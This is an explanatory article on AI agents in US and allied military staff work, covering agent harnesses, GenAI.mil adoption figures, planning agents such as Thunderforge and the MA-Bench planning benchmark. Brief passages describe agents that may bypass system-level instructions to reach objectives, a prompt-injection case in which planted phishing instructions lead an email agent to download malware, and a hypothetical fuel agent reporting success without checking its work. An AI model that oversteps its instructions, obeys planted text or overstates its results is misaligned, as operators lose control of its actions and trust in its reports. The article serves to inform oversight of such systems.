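# AI agents in military staff work and cyber operations

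## What separates a military AI agent from a chat assistant

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal without a new prompt for each. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A chat assistant uses the same kind of model, but it answers prompts with text and changes nothing outside the conversation. In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) and some of its allies began moving from chat assistants to agents in offices, planning staffs, targeting cells and cyber commands.

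A chat assistant's wrong answer does no damage until someone acts on it, but an agent's wrong action may do damage at once. An agent with the right permissions can order supplies or rewrite a firewall rule by itself, and whether anyone checks first depends on how people have set it up. The number of military agents with such permissions is much less clear than the announcements suggest, partly because officials and vendors also use the word "agent" for systems that have none.

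### The loop and the harness

On its own, a model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, the agent that his employer OpenAI sells for writing software. Military agents do other jobs, but he presents the loop as common to every AI agent:

1. **Goal.** A person or another program supplies a task. The harness puts it into a prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the surroundings.
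2. **Plan.** The model reads the prompt and generates text, which may include a plan. Codex has a tool whose only job is to keep that plan up to date.
3. **Tool call.** If the model needs something, it writes a request in a fixed format: the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The model runs nothing. The harness does.
4. **Result.** The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
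5. **Next step.** The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes a closing message. The closing message ends the loop.

According to Bolin, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls between receiving a request and sending its closing message. That message is often the least important thing the agent produces. A coding agent's main product is the code it changes on someone's machine.

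How the harness handles memory matters a good deal in a military setting. Codex sends the whole conversation history to the model with every request, and when that history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a condensed version. An agent deep into a long job therefore works from a summary of its earlier steps.

A harness also limits what the agent can do. Codex gives the model written instructions on which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user for permission, and it runs commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. That sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions, so a single new connection can make the harness unsafe. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other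 cyber agencies, warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. Running an agent from an account without the right to delete is therefore a stronger safeguard than a prompt that forbids deletion.

### One job, done both ways

A headquarters staff is the officers and specialists who work for a commander. US staffs have numbered sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics. They collect reports, prepare courses of action (the alternative plans from which a commander chooses), turn the chosen plan into orders and track what happens. Much of this work is taking information out of one system, reshaping it and entering it into another, which is the kind of work that an agent can take over.

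In a hypothetical case, a logistics officer wants to know which units are short of fuel. The chat assistant cannot access the fuel reports, so the officer exports this morning's table and pastes it in. The assistant lists three battalions with less than two days' supply and drafts a resupply request for each. The officer remembers that one of them received a delivery last night, after reporting, and removes it from the list. The officer then files the other two requests in the logistics system, having lost a minute to the outdated report.

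Now the officer gives an agent the same job of finding every unit with under two days of fuel and requesting resupply. The agent has access to the logistics database and can file requests. The model calls for the current fuel levels, and the harness runs the query under an account that an administrator has set up. The query returns the same three battalions. The model calls the request tool three times, receives three request numbers and reports that it has filed the requests. It never checked whether last night's deliveries had already resupplied the third battalion. The third request is now in the supply system, and somebody may already be loading a truck, but the officer has only a message suggesting that the job succeeded.

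An agent can check forty units against the delivery records in seconds, which an officer pasting a table into a chat assistant will probably not do, and the agent might well make fewer mistakes over a year. But its mistakes enter the supply system directly, whereas a chat assistant's mistakes go first to an officer, who can catch them.

There are options between these two that keep the same model and are easier than swapping it. An administrator can omit the request tool, so that the agent reads the database and writes a draft, or the harness can hold each request until the officer approves it.

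### Commands, cyber teams and networks

A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several military services, either across a region or for one function. US Indo-Pacific Command is a regional command, where the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) launched Agent Network, a project that begins with targeting agents. US Cyber Command (CYBERCOM) is a functional command. It directs military cyber operations through components such as Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), and its commander also runs the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

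The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes three official kinds of cyber work. Offensive operations project power in and through cyberspace, and defensive operations protect the Pentagon's networks and other friendly ones. The third kind is the daily work of building, configuring and running the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), the Pentagon's global set of networks. CYBERCOM's operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, has 133 teams. Combat mission teams carry out operations in support of the combatant commands, protection teams defend the DODIN, and support teams supply analysis and planning. National mission teams don't fit neatly into one kind, because they defend the country by watching adversaries, blocking their attacks and manoeuvring against them.

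These teams numbered about 6,200 people in 2018. The GAO (2025), Congress's audit office, counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in cyberspace operations across almost 440 organisations, so most of the people an agent might help or replace work outside these teams. The word "defensive" also describes an agent's purpose and is a poor guide to its power. An agent that cuts an infected computer off from the network is defending the network, but it is also changing a military system.

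The networks themselves divide by secrecy. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic and connects to the internet through guarded access points, while SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret. For commercial cloud services, which is how most new AI models arrive, the Pentagon adds a scale of Impact Levels. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, defines the three that matter most here as follows, or rather defines two of them:

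- **Impact Level 5** covers unclassified information that needs strong protection, including data from unclassified national security systems.
- **Impact Level 6** covers information classified up to secret, which users reach over SIPRNet or other approved circuits.
- **Impact Level 7** does not appear in the guide, which leaves out missions above secret. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

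The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 opened Impact Levels 6 and 7 to AI from eight companies, though Breaking Defense noted that the announcements did not say when the models would be available there. An Impact Level rates how sensitive data are and how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or lost them, but it doesn't determine what an AI system may do with them. An agent that can order a convoy's worth of fuel on an unclassified network can therefore have more power to act than a chat assistant on a secret one.

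### Four questions

The level of the network and the name of the product therefore settle very little. Four questions settle more.

Read access determines how useful a system is and who can attack it. An agent that reads incoming email will also read hostile email, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe attackers who plant instructions in phishing messages so that an email-monitoring agent downloads malware. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most military uses.

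**What can it change?** The six agencies say an agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce. Their hypothetical example is a procurement agent, similar to the fuel request. An organisation gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

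**Who or what starts the agent?** When an officer types a request, at least one person knows that the agent is running. Designers can also set triggers, such as a security alert or a new report, that make an agent act without a request. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a job. Friar and Payne (2025) remark in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* that the United States has historically avoided AI that acts proactively, especially where lethal force is involved. Their survey, written for a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, was limited to four hours of research, so the remark is more a lead to follow up than a finding.

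Human oversight of an agent depends on what a person approves and when. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. The timing of an approval matters as much as its content. Approving a goal at eight in the morning is different from approving the request the agent files at noon. The agencies point out that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a permission that is out of date.

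The fuel job gives these answers:

| | Chat assistant | Agent that reads and drafts | Agent that files requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | What the officer pastes in | The logistics database | The logistics database |
| What can it change? | Nothing | Nothing | The supply system |
| Who or what starts it? | The officer | The officer or a trigger | The officer or a trigger |
| What does a person approve, and when? | The officer files every request | The officer files every request | Each request, or the whole job in advance |
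| Position | Advisory presence | Advisory presence | Operational access |

An AI system has *advisory presence* when its output has no effect until a person carries it into another system. It has *operational access* when its own actions can change a military system or network, or start a task in it. An agent that needs an officer's approval to file a request still has operational access, because the agent does the filing, though the approval makes that access safer. A tool that sounds harmless can also give an agent operational access. If a "search" sends a drone to take a new picture, the agent has started a task, even though the officer only asked a question.

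A system that only advises can still do harm. *Lost in Definition*, a January 2026 brief by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates this with a hypothetical military organisation that deploys a simple planning assistant. The organisation later finds that its staff debate options less and cannot tell who is responsible for a flawed decision. The assistant's permissions would not reveal these problems, so the brief proposes a longer list of questions, including who answers for the system's actions and which human routines it disrupts. Permissions do have the advantage that an outsider can check them.

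### Which systems count as agents

The same brief compares how leading companies define an agent. Seven features recur: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception of the surroundings. The companies agree only on autonomy, and they define it differently. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but the consultancy McKinsey appears to include them, since it says that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already encountered a rudimentary agent.

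Governments were slow to offer a better definition. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* still used IBM's, and cited a Pentagon information centre's statement that it knew of no official guidance specifically on agentic AI. In May, the six cyber agencies partly filled the gap by describing agentic systems as ones that rely on an AI model to interpret the world, make decisions and take actions. They contrast these with generative AI, whose output is for people to use or act on. This is close to the distinction between operational access and advisory presence.

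Sources disagree about whether agency comes in degrees. Friar and Payne say it does, with more complex, adaptable and independent systems being more agentic. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on AI law, instead argues that the change is structural and happens when a system goes from giving a single answer to working in repeated loops with tools. It says laws written around a sliding scale miss the parts that create autonomy, such as permissions and sandboxes. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* argues that too much attention to the label distracts from what a system can do and what its deployment enables. That is surely right for a general deciding what to connect to a supply database, but anyone who wants to count agents still needs the label.

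Atalan and his co-authors describe vendors who call basic automation an agent to charge more for it, and vendors who call powerful tool-using systems simple assistants to avoid scrutiny. Public counts of agents mostly have the first problem, because a bigger number makes its publisher look better. In its May 2026 announcement, issued under the name War Department, the Pentagon credited users of its GenAI.mil platform with "deploying hundreds of thousands of agents in only five months". It did not break the total down by what the agents can read or change. GovConWire, a trade outlet for government contractors, reports that the uses start with tasks as basic as writing memos and reviewing email. Such a total counts a tool that only tidies memos the same as one that could file a fuel request.

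## Office agents built by staff on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's web portal for commercial AI models, began as a chat assistant. When it opened on 9 December 2025, it offered one product, Gemini for Government, a version of Google's models cleared for sensitive unclassified information. Staff found out from a pop-up on their work computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop, a news site on military technology, that people in the office wondered if they had been hacked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth settled the matter with a memo telling every member of the department to start using the portal immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

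GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users by early February, according to a Pentagon official cited by DefenseScoop, and every armed service except the Coast Guard had adopted it. Users could upload documents, ask questions about them and get drafts back.

On 10 March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool for building agents without writing code, to GenAI.mil. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* offered the tool to all three million personnel and said its agents could perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared directly with colleagues. Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) described more modest uses in repetitive administrative work, such as drafting notes for upcoming meetings, listing action items from team calls and preparing award submissions for employees. The tool also came with eight ready-made agents for people who didn't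 want to build their own, according to 9to5Google.

### Building one agent

Google publishes instructions for the commercial version of the tool, which it now calls Workflow Builder. The GenAI.mil edition may lack some of the features. Suppose an operations officer wants an agent that turns notes from an exercise into a draft after-action report, the document in which a unit records what it did and what it learned. Going by the instructions from Google Cloud, the officer would do roughly this:

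1. Describe the job in ordinary language. "Write an after-action report" is too vague. Google recommends spelling out the length, the format and what to leave out, and telling the agent to ask for anything it needs.
2. Try the first version. The tool turns the description into a working agent with a live preview beside it. The officer can then rewrite the instructions or change the model, choosing a fast one for simple lookups or a larger one for combining many documents.
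3. Give it something to read. The officer switches on data sources that an administrator has already connected, and uploads files such as the unit's report template.
4. Divide the work, if it needs dividing. One sub-agent could put events in order while another pulls out the lessons.
5. Test it, publish it and share it with particular colleagues or groups. The officer can also set a schedule, so that the agent runs every Friday without anyone asking.

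Uploaded files go into the model's prompt again at every turn, up to a limit of 800,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For long manuals, Google recommends a connected data store instead. The Pentagon has been building that kind of shared material, and in June the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil.

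These agents are mostly saved sets of instructions with some files attached. That explains how people could build so many so quickly, and suggests that a fair number are chat assistants given extra background information.

### What the agents can do outside the portal

Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*, which covers the commercial product, describes automated workflows that run across email and calendars. It explains that an agent can use only the connectors, tools and permissions that an administrator has provided. A connector links the agent to another system, so the reach of a GenAI.mil agent depends on which connectors the Pentagon's administrators have turned on. Neither the Pentagon's launch announcement nor Google's lists them. Google's stated goal is for people to build agents, which Google Cloud describes as connecting securely to "existing systems and enterprise applications".

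Nearly all the agents that officials cite as examples produce documents. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) quotes an unnamed Pentagon official on the most popular ones, which draft after-action reports and staff estimates (formal assessments of what an operation would need). Others describe images in writing or analyse financial data. These agents only advise, and a person is supposed to review the draft before submitting it.

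"Supposed to" describes a rule for users, though, and the harness may or may not enforce it. Breaking Defense explains that agents in general can reply to emails and update software, but doesn't report that any GenAI.mil agent does either. An administrator could check this quickly, but from outside, the reasonable guess is that most of these agents only read and draft, and a few may do more.

### Users, agents and sessions

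Officials have released usage figures almost every month, but the figures don't all count the same thing. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that a million and a half people were using AI "every day". Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) reported that in September Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said 1.7 million people had ever used the platform and about half a million of them used it nearly every day. Michael's figure was almost certainly also a count of everyone who had ever used the platform.

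Mazol's figure also suggests that growth had stalled, because Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly the same total at the start of July. But two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a top official's claim that the platform had more users in a single week than Mazol had counted since the launch. Both figures can be correct only if Mazol and the official were counting different things.

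The agent totals have a similar problem. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering directorate, said in April that 100,000 agents were created in two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The official who talked to Breaking Defense said it took just under five weeks, which fits the launch date much better. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported a prompt count from the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

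| Date in 2026 | Who stated it | Users | Other figures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Unnamed Pentagon official | 1.1 million | | DefenseScoop |
| Mid-April | Unnamed Pentagon official | | 103,000 agents, 1.1 million agent sessions | Breaking Defense |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman | 1.2 million | 100,000 agents | DefenseScoop |
| May | Research and engineering office | 1.3 million | 57 million prompts | CDO Magazine |
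| 12 June | Emil Michael | 1.5 million | 50,000 sign-ups for training | DefenseScoop |
| 26 June | CDAO | 1.6 million | "Hundreds of thousands" of agents | CDAO |
| 22 September | James Mazol | 1.7 million | About 500,000 near-daily users | Harper |
| 24 September | Top Pentagon official | More than 2 million in one week | | Graham |

The session count is the most useful number here because it gives some indication of how much the agents were used. A session is one person using one agent once. The 1.1 million sessions across 103,000 agents average just under 11 per agent over about five weeks, or roughly two a week. Most agents probably had fewer. Breaking Defense notes that a popular agent may draw thousands of sessions a week while a niche one runs once. If only 100 agents had drawn 5,000 sessions each, the rest would average fewer than six, and some of those would presumably be builders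 testing their own agents.

The official also gave a current rate of about 180,000 sessions a week. Five weeks at that rate comes to 900,000, less than the stated total, so weekly use may already have fallen from an early peak while the number of agents kept rising, or the figures may be loosely rounded. At 180,000 sessions a week, at most about 15% of the 1.2 million users used an agent in a given week.

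Low use does not make the programme a failure, because an agent built in ten minutes takes little effort even if one clerk uses it only twice. But most of the agents in the headline total are experiments, and offices probably depend on far fewer. The later claim of "hundreds of thousands" did not include a session count, so it does not show whether use grew as fast as the number of agents.

Training has lagged well behind use. Michael's figure of 50,000, about one user in thirty, counted people who had signed up for training, and there was a waiting list. The number who had finished a course was presumably lower.

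### The claimed savings

Officials have offered several striking before-and-after figures:

| Task | Before | After | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed "two-week task" | Two weeks | 3 hours | Emil Michael |
| An annual report to Congress | 200 hours | 5 hours | Emil Michael |
| A cyber workflow in the 101st Airborne Division | 100 hours | 15 hours | Capt. Ryan Hetrick |
| A spot report (a short report on an event) for the World Cup task force | 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Capt. Ryan Hetrick |

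None of these claims comes with an explanation of how it was measured. Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers* reports that Michael called the rollout a "tremendous success" when he told reporters about the two-week task, which he did not identify. He gave the 200-hour figure while imitating a delighted employee, so it is better read as an illustration than as a result.

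Hetrick's figures deserve more weight because he was describing particular agents that his team had built with the people who would use them. He leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, which embeds with units to build tools. In November 2026, according to MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, he described building the cyber agent in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and then enlisting the cyber officers involved to spread it to others. He did not make clear whether the 15 hours are labour or elapsed time, or whether they include checking the agent's work. Whether checking is included matters even more for the spot report, because 90 seconds leaves hardly any time for a person to read it properly.

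These successes also may not have come from GenAI.mil. The task force builds with the Maven Smart System, which the military uses for targeting analysis, and the War Data Platform as well, and MeriTalk does not report which of the three the cyber agent runs on. Specialists working beside the soldiers built the agent, so it is stronger evidence for sending specialists to units than for what a clerk can do alone with Agent Designer.

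Glassman was more candid about the difficulty. He conceded that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what office workers gained when they gave up typewriters. The comparison has some merit, since offices didn't run trials before buying word processors either. He also described a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and called it their best in five years. But the team was judging its own work, and leaders have been pushing staff hard to use the platform (Glassman's word was "cattle-driving"), which gives people reasons to report that it went well. The department had also lost staff to a resignation programme. For a team that no longer has enough people to write the report, the alternative is a late report or none, and even a mediocre draft would look good compared with that.

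A decent test would be fairly easy to arrange. Two similar offices could write the same reports, with only one using the agent, and evaluators could compare the hours each office spent, including corrections, and the errors left in the finished reports.

### ChatGPT and Grok

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added two more products to GenAI.mil, ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Elon Musk's Starshield AI. Both run at Impact Level 5, as Gemini does. An official interviewed for Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text, and wanted staff to be able to choose. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials also want to avoid depending on a single supplier. Anthropic's Claude is not on the platform because the company refused to drop contract terms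 against lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The additions give staff more ways to build their own tools. ChatGPT Mil includes custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff can use the product for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. The release on Grok lists "reusable playbooks" among its features, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. It is unclear whether a custom GPT or a playbook will count as an agent in the next official total.

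More models also mean more demand for computing power. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wants models of the right size for each job. Agents probably make the shortage worse, since one that reloads its uploaded files at every turn uses far more computing power than a short question does. Stanley added that the department was reconsidering how it integrates agents and maps their workflows, which suggests that staff built 100,000 agents before anyone had mapped those workflows.

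### Keeping track of them

Officials have been enthusiastic and have argued for speed. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy at the CDAO, told a symposium in the spring that the military could not spend five or ten years on each new technology while adversaries moved faster. His colleague Robert Malpass put himself on "team 'Go Fast'", although he also praised the staff who test AI workflows for safety and reliability. Michael compared the rules to those for a web browser, which people can also misuse and which policy also covers. The comparison suits a chat assistant better than an agent that runs on a schedule, because a browser does not usually start work by itself.

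In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a Pentagon intelligence security official was just as keen on people building their own agents, but thought that tracking each one's performance would be a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

How far the official is right depends on what "governing" means. The Pentagon could review every agent once. At 15 minutes each, 103,000 agents would take about 26,000 hours, or a year's work for about 13 people. But the next day an owner can change the instructions, add a file and share the agent with another office, and the review is then out of date. Continuously checking the quality of hundreds of thousands of agents does look out of reach.

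Controlling what the agents can access is much easier, because administrators set the connectors and permissions centrally. If no connector can send a payment, no agent can send one, however many agents there are. The department can therefore limit the damage any agent can do without understanding every one of them. It does need to be strict about which connectors it allows, and every office with a useful agent will eventually ask for another.

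Permissions won't catch everything, though. At the event where Hetrick spoke, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical AI system that reads maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. When a user asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system combines this information into a list of weaknesses that no single document contained. An agent that a staff officer built in an afternoon could do the same with unclassified files, and its answer might well need a secret marking but not receive one.

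### The classification pilot

The Pentagon also plans to use AI in that decision. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale trial of automated security classification to begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. ACME is separate from GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use.

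The case for trying to automate classification is strong. The Air Force has described outdated software, a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, and frequent over-classification and high error rates among the hundreds of officials who make original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling and help allies get information they need. He also warned that it could make mistakes faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from many harmless-looking releases.

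If the trial succeeds, Feinberg's memo would make ACME more than a drafting aid. It would become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials have made. If those officials still make each decision and ACME records it, the system will be close to a searchable archive. If ACME's own output becomes the decision, it will have operational access to a process that affects nearly every office in the department, because a classification marking determines who may read a document and on which network. DefenseScoop's account of the memo doesn't specify which of these Feinberg intends.

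## Agents that draft plans and courses of action

Most agents on GenAI.mil write documents for one office. In 2025 the Pentagon also began paying for agents to help planning staffs write documents that tell thousands of people where to go and what to do. Its best-known project of this kind, Thunderforge, is a prototype at two combatant commands. Planning agents mostly advise, because a commander still picks the plan. But commanders can only pick from the options they are given, so an agent can influence the choice by leaving one out.

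### From mission to order

A joint staff, which draws on several services, plans in seven steps. Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge, claims in *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) that a plan for a whole theatre can take up to two years and that even small changes can take months. The company sells a faster method, so it has a reason to pick the slow cases. In a sudden crisis, staffs adapt existing concepts and move much faster.

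| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Possible work for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | Direction from above | A planning team and a timetable | Very little |
| 2. Mission analysis | Orders, intelligence, available forces, the commander's first guidance | Tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, risks, missing information, a one-sentence mission | Read everything and draft the analysis |
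| 3. Course of action development | The mission analysis | Several different plans | Propose plans and check them against the available forces |
| 4. Wargaming | Each plan and the enemy's likely responses | Weaknesses, expected losses, improved plans | Play the enemy, run simulations, summarise results |
| 5. Comparison | Wargame results and the commander's criteria | A recommendation | Fill in the comparison and draft the recommendation |
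| 6. Approval | The recommendation | The commander's choice | Answer questions |
| 7. Order | The chosen plan | Detailed instructions for each unit | Draft the order and its annexes |

Mission analysis matters most, since every later step relies on it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this step. It includes a fictional crisis in which Cuba's government is killing civilians, Russia and China have vetoed a UN resolution, and the US President has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast. The commander must also prepare plans for regime change, in case the President orders it. A good analysis points out that the staff must keep these plans well separated from the mission to protect civilians, because mixing them would support the claim that the United States is preparing an invasion.

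The staff might then draft one plan to patrol the zone from aircraft carriers and another to patrol it from airfields in friendly countries. It would wargame Cuba's response to each, compare the results and present them to the commander. After the commander chooses a plan, somebody has to write instructions for every squadron and ship.

A single agent could do much of the reading and drafting. In a group, each agent has a narrower job, such as summarising intelligence or playing the enemy, and a coordinating agent passes results between them.

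### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced the project on 5 March 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). It chose Scale AI to lead, with Microsoft supplying language models and the weapons company Anduril supplying Lattice, software that combines data from drones and other sensors. Defense One (2025) reported that the unit did not disclose the contract's value. The system's stated uses were developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments.

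European Command and Indo-Pacific Command were to receive Thunderforge first, and OODA Loop, a technology news site, reported a plan to expand its use afterward. Indo-Pacific Command returned to its older name, Pacific Command, in 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists Thunderforge under DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, perhaps because the system connects to a DARPA simulator.

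That connection is the most distinctive part of the design. According to Scale, the Pentagon has hundreds of simulation models, but they require specialists, a run can take days, and modelling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. Thunderforge puts agents between the planner and the models. A planner might ask in ordinary language how many aircraft the no-fly zone would need if a friendly country closed its airfields. The agents would turn the question into calls to a simulator and summarise the output. They could also change some of the variables and run the simulation again.

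DARPA's SAFE-SiM, one of the first simulators to be connected, models missions from the seabed to space, including cyber operations, faster than real time. An agent that starts a run in it has operational access in a trivial sense, because it operates a military system, but the run uses computing time and moves no forces.

By Scale's own account, testing was still under way at both commands in January 2026, and feeding live sensor data into plans was "not yet a capability". In a blog post that month, *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, two Scale managers wrote that agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight (Tadross and Jonker, 2026).

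By October, a Breaking Defense item relayed by the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) used stronger language than earlier reports, describing the technology as deployed at both commands. The item promotes an eBook from Scale, so it is probably advertising. Some planners may well be using the prototype in their work, but "deployed" could equally mean that it is installed and still being tested.

The same item contains the only performance figure. An unnamed "leading defense research organization" reportedly found that planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page the company sponsored on Defense One's website, applies the figure more broadly, to "strategic and operational planning time". Mission analysis is only one of the seven planning steps. If it takes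 a fifth of the total time, a 36% reduction saves about 7% overall.

The control groups are a good sign, and a saving of about a third on a reading-heavy task is believable. But it remains a vendor's claim without information on how many teams took part, how experienced they were or how the quality of their work was judged.

### The Army and the allies

The US Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, a tool for drafting courses of action that researchers tried with soldiers at an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. A model can produce a course of action in seconds, but a staff still needs time to read it and find its flaws.

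Britain is at an earlier stage. The government announced its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce in June 2026 with £100 million, and the taskforce reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The official page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, lists "planning and automation" as one of four areas of focus but names no planning agent in use. Companies can submit ideas through an online "front door", which the page describes as separate from any procurement. The taskforce promises to measure success by operational advantage "delivered, not technology demonstrated", but it has not yet reported any such advantage in planning.

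On 8 June 2026 the software company Systematic showed national representatives and staff at NATO headquarters in Brussels how agents in its SitaWare Insight product could help with intelligence analysis and operational planning. NATO has already selected the company's SitaWare suite for commanding land forces. Systematic's sales argument is that the agents would work inside software and with data that staffs already use, on servers that NATO controls. A separate planning tool would need new connections to those systems.

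Systematic's press release includes praise from Denmark's military representative but no test results. Its figure of more than 50 countries is for the whole suite and doesn't show how many use the agents.

South Korean defence researchers Park, Shim and Kim have published a design for an automated planning system, but no test of one. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), they warn that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature any country's real systems are. Militaries may have better tools than they admit, and companies can make claims that outsiders cannot check.

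### How well models analyse a mission

The best public evidence on planning comes from MA-Bench, released in October 2026. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. For each crisis, each of 20 models received all the documents in one prompt and wrote a mission analysis of up to 3,000 words.

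The experts also wrote 1,257 items for marking the results. Most are requirements, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. The others are traps, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, and falling into one costs 5 or 9 points. Another AI model marks every item as pass or fail, and the score is:

*Score = (points for requirements met − points lost to traps) ÷ points available for all requirements*

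Suppose there are three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one trap that deducts 9. A model that meets the first two requirements and avoids the trap scores 14/16, or 0.875. A model that meets all three but falls into the trap scores 7/16, or 0.44.

| Model | Items right | Score | Traps per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 0.574 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 0.540 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 0.514 | 4.0 |
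| GLM-5.3 | 56% | 0.505 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 0.485 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B (lowest) | 38% | 0.302 | 4.5 |

"Items right" includes the traps a model avoided. The margin of error is about ±0.08, so the order of neighbouring models means little.

Models met 58% of the requirements when they could copy an answer from a single document, 49% when they had to combine facts, and 33% when they had to infer something that no document contained. They met 72% of the requirements for restating limits on the mission, but only 31% of those for working out what information the commander would need next.

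About six in ten failures were omissions. In the Cuban scenario, one document names seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times in one analysis but wrote only "willing regional partners". A busy reviewer could easily approve that wording because it isn't false, and the staff would notice the missing names only when they needed to contact the embassies.

Changing the settings had only a modest effect on scores. Raising the amount of reasoning from low to high moved them by at most 0.08, and not always upwards. Removing the word limit raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 0.078, so the limit had kept out useful material, but longer analyses also take longer to read. The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 analyses in mid-sentence, including all those about one of the crises, so a headquarters that depended on that model would need a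 backup.

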